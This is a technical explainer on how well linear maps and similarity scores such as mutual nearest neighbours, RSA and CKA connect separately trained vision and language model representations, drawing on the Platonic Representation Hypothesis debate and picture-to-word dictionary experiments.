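# How far linear maps can translate between vision models and language models

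## What does it mean to translate between a vision model and a language model?

A vision model turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a language model does the same with a sentence. Engineers can train the two separately, one on images without text and the other on text without images. The vectors then usually differ in length, and nothing in the training ties any number in one to any number in the other. Yet the models organise some things alike. The vision model gives pictures of dogs vectors close to those of wolves, and the language model gives the word "dog" a vector close to that of "wolf". Translating between the models means using one model's vector for a thing to compute the other model's vector for the same thing. The simplest way to do this is to multiply by a single fixed matrix, and much of the research in this area measures how well this works.

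### From a picture or a sentence to one vector

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector. The vector is called the input's representation (many papers write "embedding"), and researchers take it either from the encoder's output or from one of its inner layers. The base version of DINOv2, a vision encoder from Meta, produces 768 numbers per image, while the language models used in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) produce vectors of 1,536 to 5,120 numbers. A single number in a vector seldom has a meaning that a person could name. Most of the information is in which inputs get nearby vectors and in what direction one vector lies from another.

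Most of these networks produce many vectors per item, so researchers must choose how to get a single one. A typical vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and produces a vector for each. Many also produce one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used the class token, as do Herbst and colleagues. The alternative is to average the patch vectors. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), and researchers usually average these over the whole caption. The choice matters, because Huh and colleagues found no strong sign of agreement with vision models when they used only the caption's last token.

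Representing a concept as a vector takes a further round of averaging. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) took classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under nouns, and kept those with more than 100 images. The vision vector for a class was the mean over its images. To get the word's vector, they ran Wikipedia sentences containing the word through the language model and averaged the vectors at that word across sentences. A mean over a hundred photographs of dogs keeps what they have in common and loses their individual poses and backgrounds. So a test on concept vectors is probably easier than a test on single pictures, and success on the first does not guarantee success on the second.

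### How much language the vision encoder has already had

Linguistic supervision is any language-derived training signal that a vision encoder receives. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) chose encoders that had received different amounts of it.

Vision encoders differ in how much language is involved in their training. Some learn from images alone. BEiT learns to predict the content of masked parts of a picture, MAE to reconstruct masked patches, and DINOv2 to give similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph. ImageNet classifiers involve some language. They learn to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes and never process a sentence, but the classes come from WordNet, a database that files nouns under broader nouns. A classifier therefore learns to separate two similar-looking vehicles because English has different words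 for them. CLIP involves the most language, because it learns from images paired with full captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors. This makes CLIP a jointly trained model, while a DINOv2 encoder and a text-only language model are a separately trained pair.

Vision models trained without captions or labels give the cleanest test of whether vision and language models agree without being taught to. If a matrix maps CLIP's image vectors into a language model, the captions in CLIP's training may be the whole explanation. With a classifier, the labels may have produced the word-like groupings. Merullo and colleagues have direct evidence that labels matter, since fine-tuning BEiT on classification sharply improved the captions that a language model produced from its vectors. When training used neither captions nor labels, Li and colleagues argue that the only remaining common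 source of agreement is the world. That is slightly too strong, because BEiT and MAE often learn from ImageNet's photographs, which people organised by noun, although this is a far weaker influence from language than a label on every picture.

The vocabulary in the literature can mislead here. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, call their ImageNet classifiers "text-free", which is literally true, but these encoders belong in the middle of the scale. Murphy and Brostow compared models by the inner directions that most raise the chance of a given word or class at the output. The classifiers agreed with language models on this measure. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 did no better than networks with randomised layers, although their ordinary representations do align with those of language models. (Neither has a class output of its own, so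 the researchers had to attach one, and that may account for the failure.)

### Fitting the matrix

A linear map multiplies every vector by the same matrix and may also add a constant vector. It can rotate, stretch, mix or discard directions, but it cannot apply one transformation to animals and another to vehicles.

To fit one, a researcher needs items for which both vectors are available, such as captioned photographs. Write xᵢ for the vision vector of item i and zᵢ for its language vector. Least squares picks the matrix W with the smallest total squared miss:

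minimise over W: Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

A common variant, ridge regression, adds a penalty λ‖W‖² that keeps the entries of the matrix small. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) uses ridge regression in both directions, because language may be easier to predict from vision than vision from language, or the reverse. Fitting a map uses the pairs only to set the matrix and leaves both encoders frozen, unlike joint training such as CLIP's, which trains the encoders themselves.

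Procrustes alignment is stricter. It allows only a rotation or a reflection, that is, a matrix R with RᵀR = I, so all distances between vectors survive. Put the vision vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A and the matching language vectors as the columns of B. The best R then has a closed form. Take the product BAᵀ and compute its singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular axes and another rotation:

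BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ

The formula UVᵀ drops the stretches Σ and keeps the two rotations. When the squared error is expanded, the only term that depends on R is the sum of dot products between each rotated vision vector and its language partner. The error is smallest when this sum is largest, and UVᵀ makes it as large as a rotation can. If one model's vectors have more dimensions than the other's, Li and colleagues first reduce them by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

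Murphy and Brostow fitted both a rotation and a ridge regression between language models and ImageNet classifiers, then used the mapped vectors to push the receiving model toward a chosen word or class. The rotation had 84–85% of the ridge map's effect, so stretching added little. But the ridge map had only about a quarter of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

### A worked example

Suppose that each model produces just two numbers, and that four concepts have these (invented) vectors:

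| Concept | Vision vector | Language vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| truck | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| wolf | (2, 1) | (−0.8, 2.1) |
| bus | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |

If we fit the map on dog and truck only, least squares finds the matrix that sends (x, y) to (−y, x), a quarter turn anticlockwise, which matches both training pairs exactly. Procrustes gives the same answer, because BAᵀ has the rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), both its stretches equal 4, and removing them leaves the quarter turn. The map sends wolf, which was not used in the fitting, to (−1, 2). The nearest language vector is that of "wolf", 0.22 away, and the next nearest is that of "dog", 1 away, so the map translates wolf correctly.

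The two methods give different maps if the language model puts "truck" at (−4, 0) instead. Least squares fits the new position by doubling one direction. Procrustes returns the same quarter turn as before, which leaves the truck picture at (−2, 0), half as far from the origin as it should be.

The fit is also perfect if the procedure is given false pairs from the table, the dog picture with the word "truck" and the truck picture with the word "dog". The matrix that sends (x, y) to (−x, y) matches both pairs exactly, and it is a reflection, so it satisfies even the Procrustes constraint. The error shows up only in the held-out concept, wolf, which now lands at (−2, 1), the position of "bus".

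### Why the test needs pairs that the fit did not use

The same is true for vectors of any length. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, state the general rule that a matrix mapping every source vector to its target exists exactly when every linear relation among the sources also holds among the targets. If no source vector is a weighted sum of the others, the sources have no such relations, so a perfect matrix exists whatever the targets are. With an encoder that produces 768 numbers per image, a matrix can therefore fit up to 768 training pairs exactly, even if the pairs are shuffled. Restricting the matrix still leaves much of this freedom. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, linked 768-number vectors to 384-number ones using a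 matrix with perpendicular rows of length one. By their count, it has 0.22 million free parameters, compared with roughly 0.29 million for an unrestricted matrix.

A good fit on the training pairs is almost no evidence by itself, so careful studies test the map on pairs held out from fitting. Li and colleagues fitted on 70% of the classes and tested on the other 30%, splitting by class so that two names for the same class could not end up in different sets. They then used each mapped image vector to search for the matching word among 79,059 candidates, where a random guess is right about 0.0015% of the time. When they ran the same procedure on shuffled pairs, precision stayed near chance. Murphy and Brostow went further and removed each test class's close WordNet relatives from the fitting set, so that a map could not succeed on one dog breed just because it had been fitted on another.

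Pairs also show which rotation is correct. In an idealised setting where two encoders produce vectors of k numbers that match exactly up to a rotation, Balestriero and LeCun prove that k pairs in general position determine that rotation. They also prove that the averages and correlations of unpaired data cannot determine it if both sets of vectors are whitened (rescaled to equal variance in every direction, with no correlation between directions). The false map in the example partly illustrates this problem, since it swaps all the animals with the vehicles but preserves every distance.

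### The precedent between languages

The idea came from machine translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text. They noticed that the English words for one to five and their Spanish counterparts formed similar shapes when projected to two dimensions and rotated by hand to show the similarity. So they fitted a matrix by least squares to map vectors from one language to another, using the 5,000 most frequent words and their dictionary translations, and tested it on the next 1,000. From English to Spanish, the nearest vector was the listed translation 33% of the time, and the translation was among the nearest five 51% of the time. The figures for a baseline that compared spellings were 13% and 24%. For English to Czech, where spelling helps less, the matrix's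 figures were 27% and 47%. With several billion words of training text, the Spanish figures rose to 53% and 75%. The figure of almost 90% that the paper highlights applies to roughly half of the test words, those whose mapped vectors fell close to some Spanish word.

Later researchers restricted the matrix to a rotation, then found ways to recover that rotation without a dictionary. But *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports that the best matrix varies between neighbourhoods of words, and varies more the further apart the neighbourhoods are. A single matrix is therefore only an approximation even between two languages, which have much more in common than a caption and a photograph.

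### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made this question prominent for vision and language with their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that different kinds of neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they grow and learn from more data and tasks. If so, translating between a good vision model and a good language model should be simple, and should get simpler as the models improve.

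Researchers have since disagreed about the hypothesis. Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of it for a particular family of encoders under idealised conditions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) reran the original experiment at a larger scale and concluded that image and text models share coarse categories, but found no evidence of a shared representation.

### Comparing without a map, and fitting one

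There are two ways to test whether a vision model's representations correspond to a language model's. Huh and colleagues compared the models without fitting a map between them. They computed how similar every item is to every other within each model, then used alignment scores to summarize how well the two tables of similarities agree. Merullo and colleagues trained one linear layer from a frozen image encoder into a frozen language model and examined the text the language model then produced about the image.

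The two approaches agree in the special case where the map must preserve distances. Gideoni and colleagues show that such a linear map between the models exists exactly when their tables of dot products are identical. When the tables differ, a map that stretches or discards directions may still exist, so the two approaches can disagree. If the vision vectors in the example had a third number that recorded the photograph's brightness and varied widely, brightness would determine which pictures are neighbours, and their similarities would have little in common with those in the language model. A fitted matrix would multiply the third number by zero and translate as well as before. In the other direction, no matrix could recover a photograph's brightness from the word "dog".

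## How high are the alignment scores, and what do they measure?

Researchers mostly use three scores to compare a vision model with a language model without fitting a map. Each score compares relations inside one model with relations inside the other on a set of captioned photographs. The scores count different relations and can give very different numbers for the same two models. In one experiment by Koepke and colleagues, a pair of models gets 0.12 on one score and about 0.65 on another.

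### Three scores

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score compares short lists. For item i, let Vᵢ be the k items whose vectors lie closest to it in the vision model, and Lᵢ the k closest in the language model. The score is the average share of the list that the two models have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of items, and |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| is the number of items on both lists. Researchers call the set that supplies the neighbours the gallery. A score of 1 means that every item has the same k neighbours in both models. Unrelated models score above 0 on average, because their lists can overlap by chance. Each of the language model's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on the vision model's list, so this is the chance level. It is about k/n for a large gallery, or 0.0098 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

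Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between all pairs of items in two models. The researcher ranks the pairs in each model from closest to furthest and computes the correlation between the two rankings. Every pair counts equally, including pairs of unrelated items.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. After subtracting each model's mean vector from all its vectors, write Pᵢⱼ for the dot product of items i and j in the vision model and Qᵢⱼ for the same in the language model. With the sums running over all i and j,

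CKA = Σ PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ / √(Σ Pᵢⱼ² × Σ Qᵢⱼ²)

The score equals 1 when one table of dot products is a multiple of the other. The directions in which the vectors vary most contribute most to the dot products, so a few of these directions can determine nearly the whole score.

A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that each model places five items along a line:

| Item | Position in the vision model | Position in the language model |
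|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | 1 |
| truck | 10 | 10 |
| bus | 14 | 14 |

Both models separate the animals from the vehicles. The vision model puts the dog next to the wolf, which looks like it, while the language model puts it next to the cat, which is also a pet. With k = 1, each animal has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, while the truck and the bus are each other's nearest neighbour in both. The score is 2/5 = 0.4, where chance would give 0.25. With k = 2, each animal has the other two animals as its neighbours in both models. The truck and the bus are still each other's neighbours in both, but their second neighbours differ, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8, where chance would give 0.5. RSA is 0.93 and CKA is 0.95. The different arrangement of the animals barely affects these two scores, because six of the ten pairs consist of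 an animal and a vehicle, and the models hardly differ on those.

Rotating all of one model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes none of the three scores. Adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change CKA either, because CKA subtracts the mean first. It also doesn't change the other two scores if they use straight-line distances, but most studies in this area compare the angles between vectors, which such a shift can change. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are in each list of neighbours, not on their order or distance. RSA uses the order of all the distances but not their sizes.

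All three scores are sensitive to uneven stretching, which a fitted matrix can undo. Another score, canonical correlation analysis, ignores it and treats two models as alike whenever an invertible matrix turns one set of vectors into the other, so it would suit the question of linear translation well. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the average correlation between unrelated vectors is highest when the vectors have about as many numbers as there are items. This happens for essentially the same reason that a matrix can fit shuffled pairs perfectly.

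### A score of 0.16

The experiment that made the Platonic Representation Hypothesis well known used the nearest-neighbour score. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images and captions from WIT, a collection from Wikipedia, and set k to 10. They scaled all vectors to length one and truncated the most extreme values, which tend to come from a few positions in such networks. Because it was unclear which layers should correspond, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

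"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, the measure tried first, showed only a very weak trend even among models of the same kind. The paper's explanation is that CKA is too strict, because it also compares how similar each model makes unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and agreement on those may not matter much. The nearest-neighbour score leaves such pairs out.

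The language models were trained on text alone. The vision encoders included some trained on images alone and some trained on class labels. They also included the image half of CLIP, which was trained jointly on images and text and aligned better than the others. The scores that Huh and colleagues discuss reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours, about sixteen times as many as chance would give. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

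### What happens when the gallery grows

Koepke and colleagues suspected that 1,024 items were too few. In such a small collection, an item may have no very similar items, and two models can then agree on its neighbours simply because there are no better candidates. The team kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger galleries, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a dataset collected from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2 with OpenLlama, a separately trained, text-only language model with three billion parameters.

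The score fell from 0.135 on the small gallery to 0.008 on the largest with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The scores on the largest gallery are still thousands of times the chance level, which is below one in a million at that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that a large multiple of chance is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree about neighbours at every scale, and the ones tested agree on about one neighbour in a hundred.

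The five-item example shows why the score can fall even though the models stay the same. Without the wolf, the dog and the cat are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and the k = 1 score is a perfect 1. Adding the wolf lowers the score to 0.4, although no other item has moved, because some items now have different nearest neighbours in the two models.

The same happens on a large scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1% of the gallery, and an item may only need to be another animal or another building to be among them. Ten out of 15 million are one item in 1.5 million, and a gallery that large has many pictures of almost anything. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the query is a photograph of a car. The vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, and the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Both are reasonable, but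 they are different items. When the gallery grew to a million items, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour (1 for vectors that point the same way) rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLlama, so the neighbours did get closer.

A fixed k therefore tests finer distinctions as the gallery grows. Koepke and colleagues kept the test equally coarse by setting k to a hundredth of the gallery, or 10,000 neighbours out of a million, and found roughly constant alignment at every gallery size. The original setting of 10 out of 1,024 has almost the same ratio, so the early scores measured whether the two models put an item in the same broad region and gave little information about its immediate surroundings.

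Koepke and colleagues used pairs of models from the same modality to test whether any two models would score lower with millions of candidates to choose from. Two sizes of OpenLlama kept a k = 1 score of about 0.6 throughout, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores at most halved, while the score between vision and language fell fiftyfold over the same range. Models from one family share much of their training, so they are more likely to agree, but the score between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder also fell far less than the cross-modal score.

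The scores also fell as the gallery grew when the researchers chose the best layers afresh for every gallery size, and when they used larger models, language models from the Gemma and Mistral families, or CLIP's image encoder in place of DINOv2. Detailed new captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop the decline. If anything, the score at 15 million overstates the alignment. Most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues examined in the large galleries were near-copies of the query that their duplicate filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

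### Several captions for one picture

These tests pair each image with exactly one caption, although an image can match many captions and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of allowing more matches, using a data set with 11 machine-written captions for each real image and 12 machine-made images for each text. They used DINOv2 and OpenLlama again, starting with one match per item and adding the others step by step.

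With k = 10, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as images were added to the texts, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as captions were added to the images. The result was similar on Wikipedia data, with up to five real images per caption or five real captions per image. But RSA and CKA hardly changed. As images were added, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59.

Once a text has a dozen images, each image's nearest neighbours are mostly other images made from the same text. The language side still has only one copy of that text, so its nearest neighbours have to be texts about something else. The two lists of neighbours then have almost nothing in common, and this should happen even if both models represent exactly the same scenes as alike. Koepke and colleagues therefore call the result a limitation of the score, which assumes that each item has one correct partner, and do not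 count it as evidence against alignment. A variant that uses all neighbours within a fixed radius of each query, so that their number can grow where items are crowded, stayed stable.

This also slightly weakens the evidence from the gallery experiment. Flat RSA and CKA scores do not distinguish the two cases, because both scores also stayed flat when Koepke and colleagues enlarged a gallery of ImageNet photographs. The main reason to read the fall at 15 million items as real disagreement is that scores for same-modality pairs did not fall. But both models in those pairs receive the same input, so neither side can be more crowded than the other. A web collection of 15 million pairs contains many photographs that would fit the same caption, which may explain some of the fall.

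### Correcting for chance

A score can also be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement. Gröger and colleagues identified two.

Long vectors can make CKA high even when two models are unrelated. Two random vectors with thousands of numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so in a table of dot products between such vectors, each vector's product with itself is large and the rest are comparatively small. The tables of two unrelated models therefore look alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of items, CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get longer, even if the true agreement is slight. This is a serious problem for CKA, because some language models in Huh and colleagues' experiment have eight times as many numbers per vector as there were items. The nearest-neighbour score is largely unaffected, since its chance level depends only on the number of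 neighbours (k) and the number of items (n).

Searching for the best pair of layers can also inflate the scores. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will look good even if all of them are due to chance. Deeper models have more pairs to search and are usually wider too, so larger models can appear better aligned for both reasons.

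The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure luck directly. They shuffle the captions so that the photographs have the wrong ones, repeat the whole analysis including the search over layers, and record the highest score. After 200 shuffles they sort these scores together with the real one and take the 191st of the 201 values as a threshold τ. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time. A real score s then becomes

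calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

so that anything explicable by chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for a score based on Procrustes alignment fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to items very close together showed no alignment after calibration. From this they infer that the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker, "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

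Calibration mostly removed the rise of CKA with model ability, but it did not remove the agreement itself. When Koepke and colleagues put detailed new captions on the same 1,024 images and applied the same calibration, CKA between vision and language models was still 0.66 with the shortest of these captions and 0.82 at best. A score that survives calibration can still be small, however. The score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and OpenLlama drops only to about 0.126 when corrected for the average overlap between random lists.

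Koepke and colleagues also dispute the word "local". Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, again about 1% of the gallery, and the agreement collapses when the neighbourhoods are small and the gallery is large. On this view, the local agreement that survived and the global agreement that faded both reflected the same broad categories. The objection is strong. Shuffling can show that an overlap is not luck, but not how fine the overlap is, and the experiment that varied the fineness gave evidence against local agreement. The objection does not affect the other half of Gröger and colleagues' argument, that much of the apparent growth in CKA came from longer vectors and more layers.

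### What other pairs of models score

Chance sets the bottom of the scale, but judging a score of 0.14 or 0.3 also requires knowing what clearly related models reach. Herbst and colleagues measured this on several data sets, again with k = 10 and 1,024 items. On the Wikipedia pairs, their layer-by-layer comparison gave a best score of 0.143 between a vision model and a separately trained language model (DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B). Two vision models reached 0.538 on the same images, and two language models reached about 0.5. The same-modality ceiling in this test is therefore nearer 0.5 than 1, and the best cross-modal score is a little over a quarter of it.

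Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what is visible. Herbst and colleagues also used COCO, which has concise captions that people wrote for the data set, and DOCCI, which has long, detailed ones. Their language models were Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2, text-only models built to produce one vector for a whole text. Paired with DINOv2 or DINOv3, these models scored over 0.3 on both data sets. They also compared three jointly trained models: CLIP, the related SigLIP 2 and the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B.

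| Models compared | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, separately trained | 0.143 | over 0.3 | over 0.3 |
| SigLIP 2, jointly trained | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP, jointly trained | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, jointly trained | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| Two models of the same modality | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the separately trained pairs score higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. This is surprising, since CLIP is trained to bring images and captions together. On DOCCI, this may be partly because CLIP and SigLIP 2 can take in only 77 and 64 tokens of text, so the researchers had to cut long captions into pieces and average the results. But the order was the same with shortened DOCCI captions, and COCO's captions are short to begin with. The more general explanation is probably that CLIP's training and the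 nearest-neighbour score use different comparisons. CLIP is trained to place a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, while the score only compares pictures with pictures and captions with captions.

CLIP matches pictures with captions well enough that people use it for image search, so a score of about 0.3 is compatible with useful translation between images and text. But a high score does not guarantee such translation, because a separately trained pair that scores higher than CLIP still cannot get from a picture to its caption until someone fits a map between the two models. The high scores also come from galleries of 1,024 items, so they are as coarse as those in the original experiment. Herbst and colleagues varied k from 1 to 100 and found the order of the pairs unchanged, but they did not use larger galleries.

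### Which layers and which directions agree

Herbst and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers. Between vision and language models, it was low in the early layers and highest in the later ones, with a peak of 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest score, and sometimes their score was far lower. A study that takes vectors only from the final layers can therefore underestimate how well the models agree. A plausible reason for the lower scores there is that the last layers prepare for the training task, which for most language models is predicting the next token.

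The alignment also depends on only part of each vector. Herbst and colleagues recomputed the score after compressing the vision and language vectors separately with principal component analysis. On the Wikipedia pairs, keeping enough directions to cover 40% of the variance preserved or slightly improved the score for most models. DOCCI's detailed captions required a larger share. On both data sets, about 100 language directions were enough to keep most of the alignment, although the full vectors have thousands of numbers. The score collapsed with very few directions, so the alignment depends on more than one or two large contrasts, such as living things versus objects.

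Removing the thousands of smaller directions, which might hold details that only one of the models represents, improved the score only slightly, so they cannot be the main reason the scores are modest. But the compression keeps the largest directions of each model whether or not the other model has anything similar. A direction like the brightness of the photograph in the earlier example would survive the compression and continue to lower the score, although a linear map fitted on pairs could discard it.

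## How well do fitted linear maps match pictures to words?

Li and colleagues used a fitted linear map to test whether a picture's vector leads to the right word, which none of the three alignment scores measures. They treated the task as a dictionary problem, much as Mikolov and colleagues had done for translation between languages.

### A dictionary from pictures to words

Li and colleagues paired fourteen vision models with fourteen language models. The two models in each pair were trained separately. The language models were various sizes of BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2, all trained only on text. They were released between 2018 and 2023, so the results describe an older generation. The vision models came from three families with different amounts of linguistic supervision. ResNets were trained to classify ImageNet images, SegFormers were trained first as classifiers and then to label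 the regions of a scene, and MAE models were trained without labels.

All three families had trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used 5,942 other classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, so that no vision model had learned the label of a test class. They fitted a rotation on the averaged vectors of 70% of these classes and tested it on the rest. The 79,059 candidate words were 13,460 names of ImageNet classes and 65,599 words from an English word list. A class counted as correct at 10 or 100 words if any of its names was among the 10 or 100 candidates nearest to its rotated picture vector.

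The best pair was ResNet152 with the 30-billion-parameter language model OPT-30B. The right word was the nearest for about 5% of classes, among the nearest ten for about a third, and among the nearest 100 for 64.1%. Random guessing puts the right word among the nearest 100 for 0.15% of classes, and a map fitted to shuffled words did so for 0.11%. To check whether the matches came from common words going with commonly photographed things, Li and colleagues also replaced each word's vector with only the word's length and frequency. This baseline reached 0.61%.

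Other passages of the article give different figures for the same results. In one, up to a fifth of concepts came within ten words, rather than a third. The choice of models does not explain this gap, because that passage refers to a chart of all the language models and nine vision models, apparently including ResNet152. In another passage, more than two thirds of concepts came within 100 words for ResNet152 with OPT or LLaMA-2. The separate results for different kinds of concept average about 64%, which supports the lower figure for 100 words. The figure for ten words remains uncertain.

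Li and colleagues put more weight on whether the correct word is among the 10 or 100 nearest than on whether it is the very nearest, because a picture of a car fits "car", "cars" and "automobile" equally well. They say the 10 nearest words correspond roughly to a word's grammatical forms and synonyms, and the 100 nearest to a broad class of meaning. In two of their examples from MAE and OPT-30B, words for similar things ranked above the correct one. For pictures of a carabiner, the nearest words were "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver" and "socket wrench", with "carabiner" fifth. For a student union, the list began with "community center", "training school" and "school", and the correct answer was ninth.

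However, the neighbourhoods seem to reflect spelling as well as meaning. For the royal palm, the list included "palm" and "palm tree" but also "palais", "palatinate" and "paladins", which share letters with "palm" but little meaning. This is probably because language models build rare words from shared pieces, so words with similar spellings can get similar vectors. A candidate can therefore be among the nearest 100 for a reason unrelated to the picture.

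An exact hit rate of one in 20 is low compared with maps between more similar models. Mikolov and colleagues' matrix put the right Spanish word first about a third of the time, although with a different set of candidates. Agreement between vision models can be much closer. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on image networks with the same design but different random starting points, in which a single linear layer with an added constant was enough to match their inner representations closely.

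Labels in the vision model's training raised the results, but the map works without them. ResNets did best, followed by SegFormers and then MAE, and Li and colleagues attribute this order partly to the labels. With the largest MAE model, the correct word was among the 100 nearest in OPT-30B for 54% to 57% of concepts, depending on how varied the pictures were. That is only about eight points below ResNet152, and captions and class labels can't explain MAE's result because it was trained on neither.

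### Which concepts cross well

Li and colleagues split the test concepts in four ways to find out what makes a word hard to match from pictures. They measured how varied a concept's pictures are by the average cosine distance between the pictures' vectors, and how varied a word's contexts are by the average cosine distance between its vectors from different sentences. The table gives the share of correct words that ranked among the nearest 100 for ResNet152 and OPT-30B.

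| Property of the concept | Easiest group | Middle group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | one: 57.2% | two or three: 39.6% | four or more: 25.4% |
| Frequency rank of the word | beyond 100,000: 64.0% | 10,000 to 100,000: 56.1% | top 10,000: 24.7% |
| Variety of the word's contexts | low: 67.6% | medium: 65.1% | high: 43.7% |
| Variety of the pictures | low: 70.5% | medium: 63.4% | high: 58.4% |

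Averaging explains much of this, because a word such as "crane" gets one vector from sentences about both birds and building sites, and the mean may fit neither. Common words tend to have more meanings than rare ones, so the rows for meanings and frequency probably reflect much the same problem, and Li and colleagues did not separate the two. The hardest groups in these rows also have only about 100 names each.

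Varied contexts lowered the score about twice as much as varied pictures did (24 points against 12). With MAE, the variety of the pictures made almost no difference. Much of the error therefore seems to come from how the experiment builds a word's vector. Using a separate vector for each meaning might remove some of that error without changing the models or the linear form of the map.

ImageNet consists almost entirely of nouns, so Li and colleagues tested verbs and adjectives on another collection, which has 1,690 words with at least 22 pictures each. Only these words served as candidates, so the results look better than those from the larger dictionary. A random guess would put the right word in the top 100 about 6% of the time. After being fitted on 1,337 nouns, the map for ResNet152 and OPT-30B put the right word in the top ten for 22.9% of adjectives and 13.8% of verbs, and in the top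 100 for 57.3% of adjectives and 61.2% of verbs. It almost never put the right word first.

A map fitted on the same number of words from all three parts of speech got within ten words 51.7% of the time and within 100 words 81.9%. But about four fifths of its test words were nouns. The difference could mean that a map needs some verbs and adjectives in its training pairs, or that these words are harder to match with pictures in any case.

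CLIP's image encoders, which learned from images and captions together, did much better on the same test. With the better of two CLIP encoders, a map fitted only on nouns ranked the correct word in its top ten for 52.2% of adjectives and 55.1% of verbs. A map fitted on nouns can therefore work for verbs if the vision encoder has suitable vectors for them. Li and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair to the other vision models because CLIP trained on far more varied data, so captions may not fully explain its better results.

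### How few pairs are enough

Li and colleagues also cut the number of pairs used for fitting. With 297 pairs, or 5% of the dictionary, the map still scored well above the baseline, which was just under 2% for 100 words in this version of the test. This may seem surprising, because ResNet152 produces 2,048 numbers per picture, and 297 pairs are too few to determine most of a rotation between vectors of that length.

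The reason is probably that the concept vectors use few of the available directions. Using principal component analysis, Li and colleagues found that 256 directions accounted for about 98% of the variation in ResNet152's vectors and 97% in MAE's. A few hundred pairs can determine most of the map's effect on these directions, and its effect on the others hardly matters. OPT-30B's word vectors are more spread out, with only 49% of their variation in the first 256 directions.

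In the same analysis, Li and colleagues had to shorten OPT-30B's vectors before the fit, because a rotation requires both models' vectors to have the same number of entries. The vectors kept 84% of their variation when shortened to ResNet152's 2,048 entries, but only 76% when shortened to MAE's 1,280. The shortening may have removed some of what distinguishes one word from another.

### From average concepts to single pictures

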